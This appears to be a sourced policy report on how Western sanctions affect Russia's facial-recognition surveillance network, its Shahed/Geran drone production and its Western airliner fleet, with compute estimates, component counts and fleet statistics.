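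Moscow's network used algorithms from three Russian companies, NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian, and from Synesis of Belarus. Reuters found that NtechLab and VisionLabs had used Nvidia graphics processors and that Synesis had used Intel processors. Nvidia and Intel said they stopped shipments to Russia in March 2022. But customs records showed that at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products, at least 57 of them containing graphics processors, and at least $457 million worth of Intel products arrived through third parties between April and October that year. The article does not link these shipments to Moscow's cameras or establish which chips the city's servers used.

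The software came from Russia and Belarus, so no Western company could withdraw it. The city also had several suppliers. NtechLab told Reuters that the metro had stopped using its technology by 2022, but the detentions there continued.

### More cameras, more regions and new targets

The network has grown since the controls took effect. *Moscow government plans to spend over €374m on video surveillance* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, October 2022) cited the mayor's office's count of 213,000 cameras. By August 2026 there were over 287,000, according to Anton Frolov of the camera company RVi Group, quoted in *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями* (REGIONS.ru, 2026).

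| Date | Cameras in Moscow's system | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 160,000, of which over 3,000 had face recognition | City IT department, in Masri |
| October 2022 | 213,000 | Mayor's office, in Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| Mid-2023 | 225,000, nearly all with face recognition | City government, in Troitskiy |
| August 2026 | Over 287,000 | Camera company executive, in REGIONS.ru |

On these figures, the city added about 11,000 cameras a year before October 2022 and about 19,000 a year afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the last count comes from an industry executive and the city may have changed which cameras it counts. Moscow has also been connecting cameras that others paid for. Since 2025, for instance, every construction site has had to install cameras and link them to the city's data centre. Processing their video still takes hardware, so the increase is hard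 to reconcile with a serious shortage of computing power.

National figures are less reliable. Shadaev, the digital development minister, said in 2024 that Russia had a million cameras, a third of them connected to face recognition. Troitskiy points out that regional governments' websites already implied more than half a million connected cameras in 2023, and that nobody has independently audited the numbers.

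NtechLab's system was working in five Russian regions in 2021 and 60 by October 2023, according to an investigation of leaked Kremlin documents published by VSquare. By May 2026 it was in 77, according to www1.ru. The EU imposed sanctions on NtechLab and Tevian in July 2023 for their part in the detention of protesters, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024), which also found that both companies had used gig workers around the world to help train their software.

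Some of these regional systems are much smaller than Moscow's. The one in Novosibirsk Oblast processes video from 1,400 city cameras, about 0.5% of Moscow's total. Sergey Chemezov, head of the state corporation Rostec, told Putin that the Novosibirsk system helped find nearly 3,000 criminals and more than 120 missing children in 2025. A human rights lawyer told the EU's asylum agency that poorer regions have less capacity for surveillance than Moscow or Tatarstan (EUAA, *Surveillance of the population*).

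Officials' arrest figures call for caution. In August 2026, while leading the ruling party's election list, Sobyanin said that Sfera was operating in 60 regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 wanted people in a year, according to Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. In November he gave a total of 18,600 since 2021, according to the city news agency's *Собянин представил Путину ИИ-сервисы, помогающие управлять мегаполисом* (2026). The two figures are compatible only if the first covers the whole country and the second covers only Moscow.

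If so, Moscow's police have averaged a little over 3,000 such detentions a year. Human Rights Watch's *Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* reports that the metro system alone detected 221 wanted suspects in July 2021, a rate of about 2,700 a year. Judging by these figures, the network seems neither to have collapsed nor to have improved greatly, although a cumulative total could obscure a decline in recent years.

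Migrants have become a major target of biometric surveillance. Moscow's system for biometric control of migrants' entry and movement was being introduced in 11 more regions in August 2026, according to Moskva 24's *Столичная система биометрического контроля внедряется в 11 регионах* (2026). In St Petersburg, about 50,000 of the city's 102,000 cameras had software that guesses a passer-by's ethnicity by August 2025, EUAA reports, and the authorities want to use it to monitor gatherings of immigrants. Developers are also adding recognition by silhouette and gait to identify people whose faces are not visible.

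Other uses are nominally commercial. Face Pay, which lets metro passengers pay by looking at a camera, spread from Moscow to Kazan, Nizhny Novgorod, Yekaterinburg, Samara and St Petersburg in 2024 and 2025. *Russia plans wider use of biometrics across public life* (Gerden, 2026) describes plans for more biometrics in transport, shops and public services.

The police also continued to use face recognition for political purposes. Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024) reported that in March 2024 the police used it to find and arrest people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It is much less clear how often this happened in 2025 and 2026, because the officials' totals cover wanted criminals and missing people and do not count political cases separately.

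### Why old chips are enough

Face matching needs little computing power by the standards of modern AI. Suppose that all 287,000 cameras send video around the clock, that the software searches five frames a second from each, and that each camera sees one new face every second. The last assumption is far too high for a courtyard at night. A typical detection network needs around 10 billion operations per frame, and a typical template network around 25 billion per face. The whole city then needs:

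287,000 × (5 × 10¹⁰ + 2.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

An H100 working at 30 percent of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so about 70 of them could do this work. About 8,000 GeForce GTX 1080s, a graphics card Nvidia launched for video games in 2016, could also do it. Decoding the video takes extra hardware, though ordinary processors can do it, and sharper images would increase the number of chips needed. But even if this estimate is ten times too low, the city would need about 700 H100s, fewer than the 800 to 2,000 that Russia could have bought with the €100 million in Yle's customs data.

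Searching the watch list adds very little computation. A template of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so 100,000 of them take up about 200 megabytes. Comparing one face with all of them takes about 100 million operations, far fewer than making the template does. Even templates for all 13 million or so Muscovites would fit in the memory of one ordinary server.

Training a large language model is a different kind of task. The biggest models of 2023 took on the order of 10²⁵ operations to train. The hypothetical city system above, running day and night, would need about 15 years to do that much arithmetic. The chips in a training run must also exchange results constantly over very fast links, so a few slow or missing machines can hold up the rest. With face matching, each camera's video is a separate job. The city can spread the work over old and mismatched servers in several buildings,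 and if one fails, only some of the cameras go dark. (Transcribing and reading a whole population's phone calls would be a heavier task.)

Even training a face-recognition model needs only modest hardware. NtechLab trained its early models on GTX 1080 and Titan X graphics cards, according to NVIDIA. Anyone could buy those cards in a shop. The company then ran its commercial product on graphics processors in Amazon's cloud. Today's models are probably larger, but developers need to train one only occasionally and can then copy it to every region.

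Some of the video processing can also move into the cameras. ICT.Moscow's *The creation of a unified video surveillance system is being discussed* (2021) describes a proposal for a national platform in which cameras with their own computing modules would send video to data centres only after recognising an incident. This would require many more chips, though much simpler ones than an H100, and would reduce the load on data links and central servers.

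### Delays, costs and the origin of the hardware

The best evidence of a setback comes from the federal government's plan to link the regional systems. The government originally wanted unified access to 1.2 million cameras at a cost of about $1.1 billion, but the budget deficit led it to look for a much cheaper option, according to The Bell's *Russian authorities forced to save money on video surveillance*. It planned to save part of the money by making residents pay for cameras in their own apartment blocks. Shadaev presented a plan with the same idea in November 2023, according to Meduza's *Russian ministry proposes five-million-camera unified surveillance system* (2023). The ministry apparently wanted more cameras than before, despite its smaller budget.

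The ministry was still planning the federal platform for 2025–2026. Experts objected that central storage made little sense because long-distance data links were expensive and infrastructure was lacking, www1.ru reported in *Ministry of Digital Development to create a video surveillance platform* (2025). None of these accounts cites a shortage of accelerators as a cause. Sanctions may have contributed indirectly by straining the budget and raising the price of servers and network equipment, but the war was a much larger expense.

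The state telecoms company Rostelecom was still installing cameras in 2024, adding more than 414,000 in the first nine months, according to Biometric Update's *Russia spends 1b on video surveillance purchases*. Commercial camera sales fell, but probably because of a law that allows only the state to handle biometric data.

Moscow's contracts suggest that recognition software is a small part of the network's cost. In 2022 the city agreed to pay close to 800 million roubles over two years for technical support of its four algorithms, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022). Later that year it offered companies 23.3 billion roubles over five years to supply video from the cameras to its data centre. The annual cost is about 4.7 billion roubles for video and 0.4 billion for the algorithms. Servers are probably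 a separate expense, but most of this spending is on cameras, cables and maintenance, which export controls on accelerators do not cover.

The metro offers a rare view of the server hardware. In February 2025 it sought 650 Russian-made servers for Face Pay for 1.16 billion roubles, as www1.ru reported in *Столичный метрополитен закупит серверы для внедрения Face Pay на всех турникетах* (2025). That is about 1.8 million roubles each, or roughly $20,000, which is less than the price of a single H100. A server full of modern Nvidia accelerators costs at least $1 million in Russia. The metro evidently believed that cheap machines could recognise a passenger and open a gate within 1.5 seconds.

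The server is "Russian-made" in the sense that a company assembles it in Russia. The tender report does not name the processors, but they are almost certainly foreign, whether from old stock, parallel imports or China, because Russia cannot manufacture modern ones. The Insider's *Poor man's lend-lease* found that Russia was also still importing programmable chips from the American companies Intel and AMD that can be used for face recognition, missile guidance and internet censorship.

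A switch to Chinese equipment is plausible but hard to confirm. VisionLabs agreed in 2020 to adapt its software to Huawei's Atlas accelerators, according to Biometric Update's *VisionLabs brings facial recognition to Atlas AI accelerator with Huawei partnership*. At around the same time, Sitronics, one of the largest technology suppliers to Moscow's IT department, was preparing to produce Huawei equipment in Russia, according to *Локализация оборудования Huawei в России*, a presentation by its vice-president, Трохин. Moscow therefore had a possible source of Chinese equipment before the 2022 controls, but it is unknown whether the city used it. State buyers cut their purchases of Lenovo, IBM and Hitachi servers by a factor of 2.6 in early 2025, according to the hosting company Atlex's *Server market for the public sector*. Lenovo is Chinese, so this was more a shift towards Russian brands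 than from American to Chinese ones.

Nobody outside the city government can say how many accelerators the system uses, how old they are or how many have failed. There is also no public count of broken cameras, missed matches or wrongful stops. Equipment could be wearing out without any visible effect if the city keeps spares or lets the software check fewer frames per second. The next large bill will come in about 2027, when the five-year video contracts from 2022 run out and the city has to negotiate replacements at much higher hardware prices.

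## Russia's attack drones and their imported parts

Unlike Moscow's cameras, which can work for years, an attack drone flies only once, so Russia needs imported parts for each new one. Its drone programme therefore tests whether a sanctioned state can maintain and increase a steady supply of parts. The main example is the Shahed-136, a cheap Iranian drone that carries a warhead hundreds of miles and whose Russian version is called the Geran-2. A new regime that wanted drones to watch or threaten its own population would mostly need smaller ones, but they would use similar chips, motors and radios.

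### From Iranian deliveries to Russian factories

Russia received its first Iranian-made Shahed drones in mid-August 2022, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). That November, Russian officials travelled to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drone in Russia. A factory at Alabuga, in the Russian region of Tatarstan, began by assembling Iranian components. A second factory, in Izhevsk, started production in 2023 and replaced the Iranian engine with a Chinese one, both copied from the same German design.

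Drones made in Russia had reached the battlefield by July 2023. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined two that Ukraine shot down that month. It found parts from at least 22 companies in seven countries, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones*.

Production then grew quickly. Alabuga made at least 4,700 drones between January and August 2024, or about 590 a month, according to an estimate cited in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report written with CAR. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence officials said that Russia planned to make roughly 11,000 strike drones that month, TechRadar reported. That target covers several types of drone from more than one factory. But even if only a quarter of them were Gerans,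 meeting the target would bring monthly Geran output to more than four times Alabuga's 2024 rate.

These figures show little sign that a lack of parts held back production. Russia had stopped making the jet-powered Geran-3 by August 2026, but CSIS links this to a switch to two newer models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5.

### What investigators found in recovered drones

The evidence comes from wreckage, because nobody outside Russia can inspect the production line. CAR's investigators photograph weapons where they find them, record the markings on each component and ask the manufacturers to trace the sale. By April 2025 they had documented well over 12,000 components from hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. Hayes cautions that they see only some of what Ukraine recovers, often badly damaged. Brand names also don't reliably show a part's origin, because another company's factory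 may have made the chip and some parts are counterfeit.

HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, runs the largest public database of these parts. By August 2026, its War & Sanctions website listed over 5,000 foreign parts from more than 200 weapon systems. HUR publishes the details so that governments and manufacturers can block further supplies (DroneXL, 2026). It therefore has a reason to draw attention to Western parts, and the drones it examines are not a random sample.

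Other counts are based on fewer drones. KSE Institute's *Two-thirds of foreign components in drones used in attacks on Ukraine* (2023) examined 174 foreign parts from three drone models. *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%* (Romanenko, 2025) reports HUR's analysis of a Geran-2 found in May 2025. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives results for one Geran-4 and one Geran-5, which the Ukrainian defence website Militarnyi obtained.

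| Drones examined | Parts counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Shahed-type drones, 2022–2024 | Over 1,400 with an identifiable maker | All but 15 were foreign | Hayes |
| Three Russian drone models, 2023 | 174 foreign parts | 69% from American companies | KSE Institute |
| Geran-2, May 2025 | Not stated | 60–65% of electronics Chinese | Romanenko |
| Geran-4, August 2026 | 98 foreign parts | 78% American, 10% Chinese | Shumlianskyi |
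| Geran-5, September 2026 | 115 foreign parts | 70% American, 10% Chinese | Shumlianskyi |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The KSE Institute's 69 percent refers to where the companies are based, and the institute also found that China was the main supplier. Similarly, the Kyiv Independent reported an expert group's finding that 67 percent of the components came from China, some through Hong Kong. An American company's chip can easily reach Russia from a Chinese warehouse.

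The Chinese share of parts can rise without the number of American parts falling. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's presidential commissioner for sanctions policy, compared a Shahed from 2023 with one from 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Presidential Envoy*. Each contained 38 American parts, though those in the newer drone came from less well-known manufacturers. The total number of foreign parts had grown from just over 60 to more than 100, so the American share fell from about 60 percent to under 40 percent.

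Chinese parts increased from 11 to 29. Vlasiuk added that the 19 parts counted as Swiss and most of the 13 counted as Russian were also made in China. That would bring the Chinese total to about 60, which is close to HUR's percentage for the Geran-2.

The newest models appear to reverse the trend towards Chinese electronics, but this may depend on how investigators count parts. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports, based on HUR's database, that most of the Geran-4's identified parts were Chinese, but Shumlianskyi's figures for the same model show almost eight American parts for every Chinese one. Both counts could be right. A Chinese manufacturer builds the drone's flight computer specially for Alabuga, using some Western chips, so an investigator could count it as one Chinese part or as many parts, some of them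 American.

The dates on imported parts show whether Russia is using up old stock. A Geran-4 drone that Ukraine shot down on 12 August 2026 contained nearly 100 foreign parts, of which only 12 had a readable date. Seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, according to *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026). One was a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, that came from the European company STMicroelectronics and was about six months old.

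Twelve parts from one drone show that new Western chips were still reaching Alabuga more than four years after the 2022 controls, but they don't show how large Russia's stocks are. If those stocks are small, a real interruption in supply could affect production within months.

Russia has replaced more of the foreign parts in its missiles than in its drones. In CAR's sample of 3,211 components, Russian companies had made 36 percent of those in missiles but only 7 percent of those in drones. One Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024 contained many older foreign parts, but at least 90 percent of its components dated 2023 or 2024 were Russian. Russia can evidently make some of the simpler electronics. It may still import them for drones because it doesn't make enough for tens of thousands of drones, or because imports are cheaper.

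### AI computing modules

A few Russian drones carry a computer that can run AI models on board. HUR found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module for robots and computer vision, in a new series of Shaheds that was probably of Iranian origin, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 100 foreign components identified in Russian drones and missiles* (2025). Russia's smaller V2U attack drone uses a similar module. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that most of the V2U's other parts are Chinese. In August 2026, HUR announced that it had found a Jetson in a new missile, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

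Nvidia told Tom's Hardware in 2025 that Jetson modules were consumer products, that it did not sell them in Russia and that it would cut off any distributor that violated American controls. Students and start-ups buy the modules for a few hundred to about two thousand dollars each, so a handful is easy to obtain. Equipping every drone would be much harder, because at 11,000 drones a month Russia would need as many modules, all from one manufacturer.

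Vlasiuk said in May 2026 that American efforts to stop the supply of Western AI modules had probably kept Russia from using AI widely in its Shaheds (Institute for the Study of War, 2026). His job is to persuade governments that sanctions work and need tightening, so his judgement is not independent. Russia may also have felt less need for the modules after fitting its drones with radio links that let human operators control them in flight.

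Blocking Nvidia's modules may only delay the use of AI in Russian drones. CSIS describes a Chinese camera with built-in computer vision on some Gerans, and ArmyInform lists the same camera among the parts found in a Geran-4. These cameras could replace Nvidia's modules if Chinese companies can supply enough of them.

### Why ordinary chips leak more than AI servers

Export controls already cover most of the parts in these drones, and the difficulty is enforcing them. Hayes reports that less than 10 percent of the components in CAR's sample fell outside the "common high priority" list, which Risinger and Hilgenstock also used to track Russia's imports.

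| | Ordinary drone chips | AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Hundreds; CAR's weapons sample included about 300 | Nvidia and a few competitors |
| Sellers | Distributors, wholesalers and online shops | Server brands and specialist resellers |
| Typical price | Cents to tens of dollars per chip | Hundreds of thousands of dollars per server |
| Identification | Often only a batch or date code | Serial numbers on servers and accelerators |
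| Substitutes | Often several, including Chinese ones | Few, with Chinese accelerators in short supply |

A rough calculation shows that Russia's chip purchases need not attract much attention. If Russia builds 11,000 drones a month and each contains 100 foreign chips, it needs 1.1 million chips a month, which would weigh roughly a tonne at about a gram each. A year's supply would be about 13 million, or one in every 75,000 of the roughly one trillion devices that the world's chipmakers ship annually. Russia's suppliers could divide the orders among hundreds of buyers. By contrast, a single AI server can weigh more than 100 kilograms and cost as much as a house, so its seller has good reason to know the customer.

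Ordinary chips are also widely used in civilian products. A component manufacturer in the European Union told CAR that its product went into many civilian systems and was sold through several layers of distributors, and that it could not track later sales, some of them online. Rules against military use can work only if the exporter knows or suspects what the final buyer intends. CAR found no evidence that the manufacturers had sold directly to the weapons programmes or had known how the buyers would use the parts.

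Manufacturers can still help keep their parts out of Russian drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026) reports that Dutch components became noticeably rarer after Ukrainian officials worked with the chipmaker NXP and with regulators. STMicroelectronics, by contrast, received about 50 serial numbers of recovered parts and dismissed the parts as small components that posed no serious problem, according to Vlasiuk. The company told Yurchenko that it had a comprehensive programme for complying with trade rules, but did not explain how the microcontroller had reached Russia.

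Distributors may be the most promising target for enforcement. CAR traced hundreds of supply chains for different manufacturers' components and found that many led to a few large distributors. RBC-Ukraine reports that American agencies closed more than a dozen supply schemes in the year to May 2026.

But when one supply route closes, manufacturers soon find another. After February 2022, a Russian maker of satellite navigation equipment for missiles immediately stopped buying from Europe and bought much more from a company in China. The Centre for Defense Strategies, a Ukrainian think tank, also found that most companies supplying parts for another Russian drone, the Molniya, were not under Western sanctions (Rushton, 2026, *Majority of companies involved in Russian Molniya drone production unsanctioned, research shows*).

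The makers of these parts cannot control them after delivery. Texas Instruments cannot switch off a processor that is already in a drone, whereas Starlink can block its terminals and has blocked Russian ones.

### Higher prices, redesigns and uneven quality

Sanctions make drone parts more expensive, though nobody has published a reliable figure for the mark-up on the chips in a Geran. In December 2025 RBC-Ukraine reported a Ukrainian assessment that Russia could not always get the components it needed, or get them in the quantity and at the price it wanted. Higher chip prices probably matter little on their own. If a drone contains 100 foreign chips at an average of $5 each, tripling their price would add $1,000 to a weapon that costs tens of thousands of dollars. By contrast, the doubling of AI server prices in Russia adds about $500,000 to the price of each machine.

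Complete assemblies cost more than chips. *A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how journalists posing as a Russian military supplier asked a Chinese company for 500 of the radio modems found in Gerans and received an invoice for $2.87 million. That is $5,740 per modem, more than ten times the $500 assumed above for all the chips. The company did not object to the military purpose. It is unclear how much of the price was a premium for selling to Russia.

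Russia has also had to redesign its drones to use parts it could get. CSIS attributes most of the changes at Izhevsk to a desire to depend less on foreign components. Engineers there replaced the Iranian satellite receiver, flight controller and warhead with Russian versions, though the engine was Chinese. Sanctions do not explain all of the redesigns, however, because Ukrainian defences caused many of the later ones. Russia added better protection against jamming as Ukraine improved its jammers, and adopted jet engines to escape interceptors.

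Substitution sometimes led to worse equipment. What appears to be a Russian technical report from 2024 attributed a rise in the share of Gerans that Ukraine intercepted, from 77 percent in February to 97 percent in May, to a design flaw in a new Russian anti-jamming antenna. CSIS is not certain that the Geran carried this antenna at the time. By January 2025 the drone had a Chinese antenna with a better layout.

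Drones from the Izhevsk factory are usually better made than those from Alabuga, which has relied more on improvised fixes, such as a mobile modem taped to the outside of the drone. Some of these fixes later became standard equipment. A higher failure rate may be acceptable for cheap weapons that fly once, if the factory can make more of them. A police drone that has to fly over a city every day would need more dependable parts.

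### Dependence on China and its export rules

Russia escaped much of the effect of Western controls by relying on China. Chinese companies now supply the Alabuga factory with flight computers built to its requirements, radio modems, and parts for jet engines that its workers assemble. The factory does more of the work than before, but the Chinese government could cut off several essential supplies at once.

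China has restricted drone exports before. In 2022 Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones, according to Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*. When China tightened its export rules in 2023 and 2024, Ukrainian companies began making more parts themselves, as The Public's *Ukraine has reached a new stage in drone production* reports. Ukraine has since greatly reduced its dependence, but still needs some Chinese parts that are hard to replace in sufficient numbers at a reasonable price. Over roughly the same period, the number of Chinese parts in Russian drones increased, so the rules evidently did not cut Russia off.

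New Chinese export controls took effect on 18 November 2026. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence for drone autopilots, more powerful engines, certain radios and motors, and related software and technology. The list includes jet engines of the kind Russia uses.

Militarnyi's *China Restricts Exports of Drone Components* (2026) points out several gaps in the rules, which leave out anti-jamming antennas, navigation modules, stabilised cameras and the small motors that move the Geran-4's control surfaces. The rules also list complete engines but not their pumps and filters, so they may have less effect on Alabuga, which assembles engines from Chinese parts. Vlasiuk called the rules "a start" and said Ukraine had given China details of the components and their manufacturers.

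A licence requirement still allows exports, and its effect depends on which applications officials approve. A ministry spokesperson said China would approve applications that met its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The rules also make some exports easier. Sellers of certain drones with shorter flight times need only register each shipment, and companies with good compliance systems and regular customers can apply for a general licence.

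China can restrict exports to one country more tightly than to others. In August 2026 it ordered strict case-by-case reviews of drone exports to the United States and barred the use of simplified procedures for them, according to MLex's *China orders stricter review of dual-use drone exports to US* (2026). The November rules contain no similar provision for Russia, and they are too recent to have changed what investigators find in wreckage. Some parts take about half a year to reach the battlefield from the factory, so drones recovered in the spring of 2027 may give the first useful evidence of whether China is enforcing the rules.

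## Airliners, factory machines and robots in Russia without their makers' support

Unlike a Geran drone, a robot that patrols the streets would have to work every day, as an airliner does, and would need replacements for its worn parts. Russia's Western-built airliners are the best-documented case of a large fleet that lost its makers' support, because regulators count them and outsiders can follow their flights.

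Soon after the invasion, Boeing and Airbus said they would close their service centres in Russia and stop supplying components (Fortune, 2022). In *February 2022 Letter*, the American aviation analyst Aboulafia (2022) expected the airlines to keep flying for a few weeks or months, first on stocks of parts and then by cannibalisation, which means stripping some aircraft to keep others working. He thought the fleet would then come to a halt, but most of it was still flying more than four years later.

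### How much of the fleet is left

Russia had 1,287 passenger aircraft in April 2022, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023). Foreign companies had built 817 of them, which carried 95 percent of passenger traffic. Russian airlines leased 700 of the foreign aircraft from owners abroad and refused to return them. The government let the airlines move most of these onto the Russian register.

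Later counts cover different groups of aircraft. The research firm Cirium found 467 Airbus and Boeing jets in operation a year into the war, down from 544 a year earlier (reported in Philip, 2023, *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts*). A count from May 2026 gives 460 (cited in UNITED24 Media, *India Tied to Supply Chains Sending Sanctioned Aircraft Parts to Russia*). The regulator's figures include cargo and regional aircraft (Interfax, 2025, *Federal Air Transport Agency expects over 300 airplanes, 200 helicopters to retire*). The newspaper Kommersant has the most detailed count of idle aircraft (summarised in Meduza, 2026, *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer*).

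| Date | Aircraft | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 544 | Airbus and Boeing jets in operation | Philip |
| April 2022 | 1,287 | All passenger aircraft | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| Early 2023 | 467 | Airbus and Boeing jets in operation | Philip |
| October 2025 | 1,135, with 1,088 in use | Airlines that operate 99% of flights | Interfax |
| May 2026 | 838, including 460 Airbus and Boeing jets | Active passenger fleet | UNITED24 Media |
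| June 2026 | 673, with 130 grounded | The 11 largest airlines | Meduza |

If the three counts of Airbus and Boeing jets are comparable, nearly all the loss came in the first year, and it may have been due to seizures rather than a lack of parts. In March 2022 Russia's transport minister said that foreign authorities had seized 78 aircraft, about as many as disappeared from Cirium's count.

The 130 idle aircraft in June 2026 made up 19 percent of the largest airlines' fleet. The state-controlled Aeroflot group had about 10 percent of its aircraft idle, which experts consider normal, while the other airlines together had 29 percent. Experts told Kommersant that even this was "not a bad result" after more than four years of sanctions.

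### From spare parts to retirement

An airline that has lost its suppliers can use up its stock of spares, buy more through third countries, strip some of its aircraft for parts, put off maintenance and finally retire the planes it can't repair. Russian airlines did most of these things at once, and began stripping aircraft before they had reliable import channels.

Airlines' early stocks of parts lasted longer because their aircraft flew less and so needed less maintenance. Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation* estimated that the fleet was flying almost 28 percent fewer hours than in 2019. At the end of 2022, the regulator allowed airlines to use parts stripped from other aircraft. By September 2023, stripping had probably involved 25 to 30 percent of all Russian aircraft, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe, though nobody had precise data. An analyst told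 the newspaper that the practice had slowed that year because parallel imports were growing.

These imports could arrive quickly. In November 2022 a Ural Airlines Airbus A320 was stuck on the ground when an American navigation device worth over $250,000 arrived in Russia. The jet was flying again a week later, according to The Business Standard's *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air*, a Reuters investigation. Reuters found at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts in customs records for roughly the first year after most of the bans took effect. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found €600 million of Airbus parts and €400 million of Boeing parts between February 2022 and September 2024, and warned that the true volume might be higher, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. The largest exporters were in the United Arab Emirates, Gabon, China and Turkey.

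Lithuanian aviation consultant Oleksandr Laneckij estimates that as many as 50 whole engines reach Russian airlines each year, according to JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*. The 460 Airbus and Boeing jets have roughly 920 engines, so 50 a year would replace about 5 percent of them. JBizNews also describes an older engine that an American supplier sold to an Indian company for $3.6 million in December 2025. Two weeks later, another Indian company shipped it to the Russian airline S7 for $5.75 million. That 60 percent mark-up is lower than the 100 percent or more that Russian buyers pay for AI servers.

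The trade in aircraft parts may depend on fewer middlemen than the chip trade. BlackSeaNews' *ФСБ контролює підпільні постачання для Boeing і Airbus до РФ* relays a report by the investigative group Dossier that one business group met up to half of the largest airlines' needs for scarce components. Security officials reportedly controlled the whole trade, worth about $1 billion a year, and the main import channel underwent a hostile takeover. If this is right, enforcement against a handful of people could do more damage than sanctions on hundreds of one-time sellers.

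### Why cannibalisation works, and when it stops working

A broken-down machine usually has only one or two bad parts and many good ones. Suppose that every aircraft needs ten critical parts, and that each part has a 10 percent chance of failing before a replacement arrives. If mechanics never swap parts between aircraft, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the fleet stays complete. If they can swap freely between identical aircraft, they run out only when the scarcest part does, so nearly 90 percent can fly. More generally, if the shares of each part still working are *s*₁, *s*₂ … *s*ₙ, the share of aircraft that can fly is:

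- without swapping, *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ;
- with unlimited swapping, the smallest of *s*₁, *s*₂ … *s*ₙ.

In practice, mechanics do worse than this because they damage parts while removing them and because aircraft of the same type have different equipment. But the calculation shows why predictions of a sudden collapse were wrong, and also where the method fails. If half the engines are unusable, half the fleet stays on the ground, however many good wheels and radios the airline has.

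By January 2025, the Russian airline S7 had grounded 31 of its 39 Airbus A320neo and A321neo aircraft, its newest jets, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2025). Pratt & Whitney, which made their engines, had found a flaw in the metal of certain parts that required early removal and inspection. Sanctions did not cause the flaw, which affected airlines around the world, but unlike S7, other airlines could send their engines to authorised workshops. S7 could not solve the problem by stripping more A320neos for parts, because they had the same type of engine.

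Older airliner models are easier to maintain. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that airlines with many newer Western jets have struggled most to find engines and parts. Pobeda, Aeroflot's low-cost subsidiary, had all 42 of its Boeing 737s in service in June 2026. RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite* reports that Russia is also bringing back Boeing 747s, which are reportedly easy to return to service because Boeing built more than 1,500 and parts are plentiful.

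In 2025 Aeroflot agreed to take eight Boeings from the cargo airline Volga-Dnepr solely to dismantle them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025). The article also cites a forecast by Ukraine's foreign intelligence service that Russia's civilian fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, but this did not happen.

Russia's aviation regulator has put off retirements by extending the service lives of Soviet-era An-24, An-26 and Yak-40 aircraft, and extra certification measures for the Superjet's engines kept several of those regional jets in service in 2025, FlightGlobal reported. Changes to the law will let Russian companies make approved copies of foreign parts. By March 2025 sanctions had forced airlines to retire 58 aircraft, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The regulator's pessimistic forecast is that 339 will be retired by 2030,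 but only 109 of those are foreign. The other 230 are domestic models, some of them 40 to 60 years old.

### More breakdowns, but not clearly more crashes

Novaya Gazeta Europe counted over 120 incidents with passenger aircraft in the first eight months of 2023, about 2.2 times the average for the same months of 2018 to 2022. It later counted more than 800 malfunctions that led to cancellations or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, up from just over 200 a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025).

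Wear alone probably would not produce a fourfold rise in one year. The newspaper took its 2025 figures from a monitoring channel, which may have begun to record more cases. JACDEC, a German air safety company, uses a narrower definition and found an average of 66 incidents a year since 2022, clearly more than in earlier years. Its chief executive, Jan-Arwed Richter, attributes part of the increase to better public information and part to shortages of certified parts such as brakes and turbine components. In The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?*, Richter says that these shortages affect schedule reliability but not "to an extent where aircraft actually crash."

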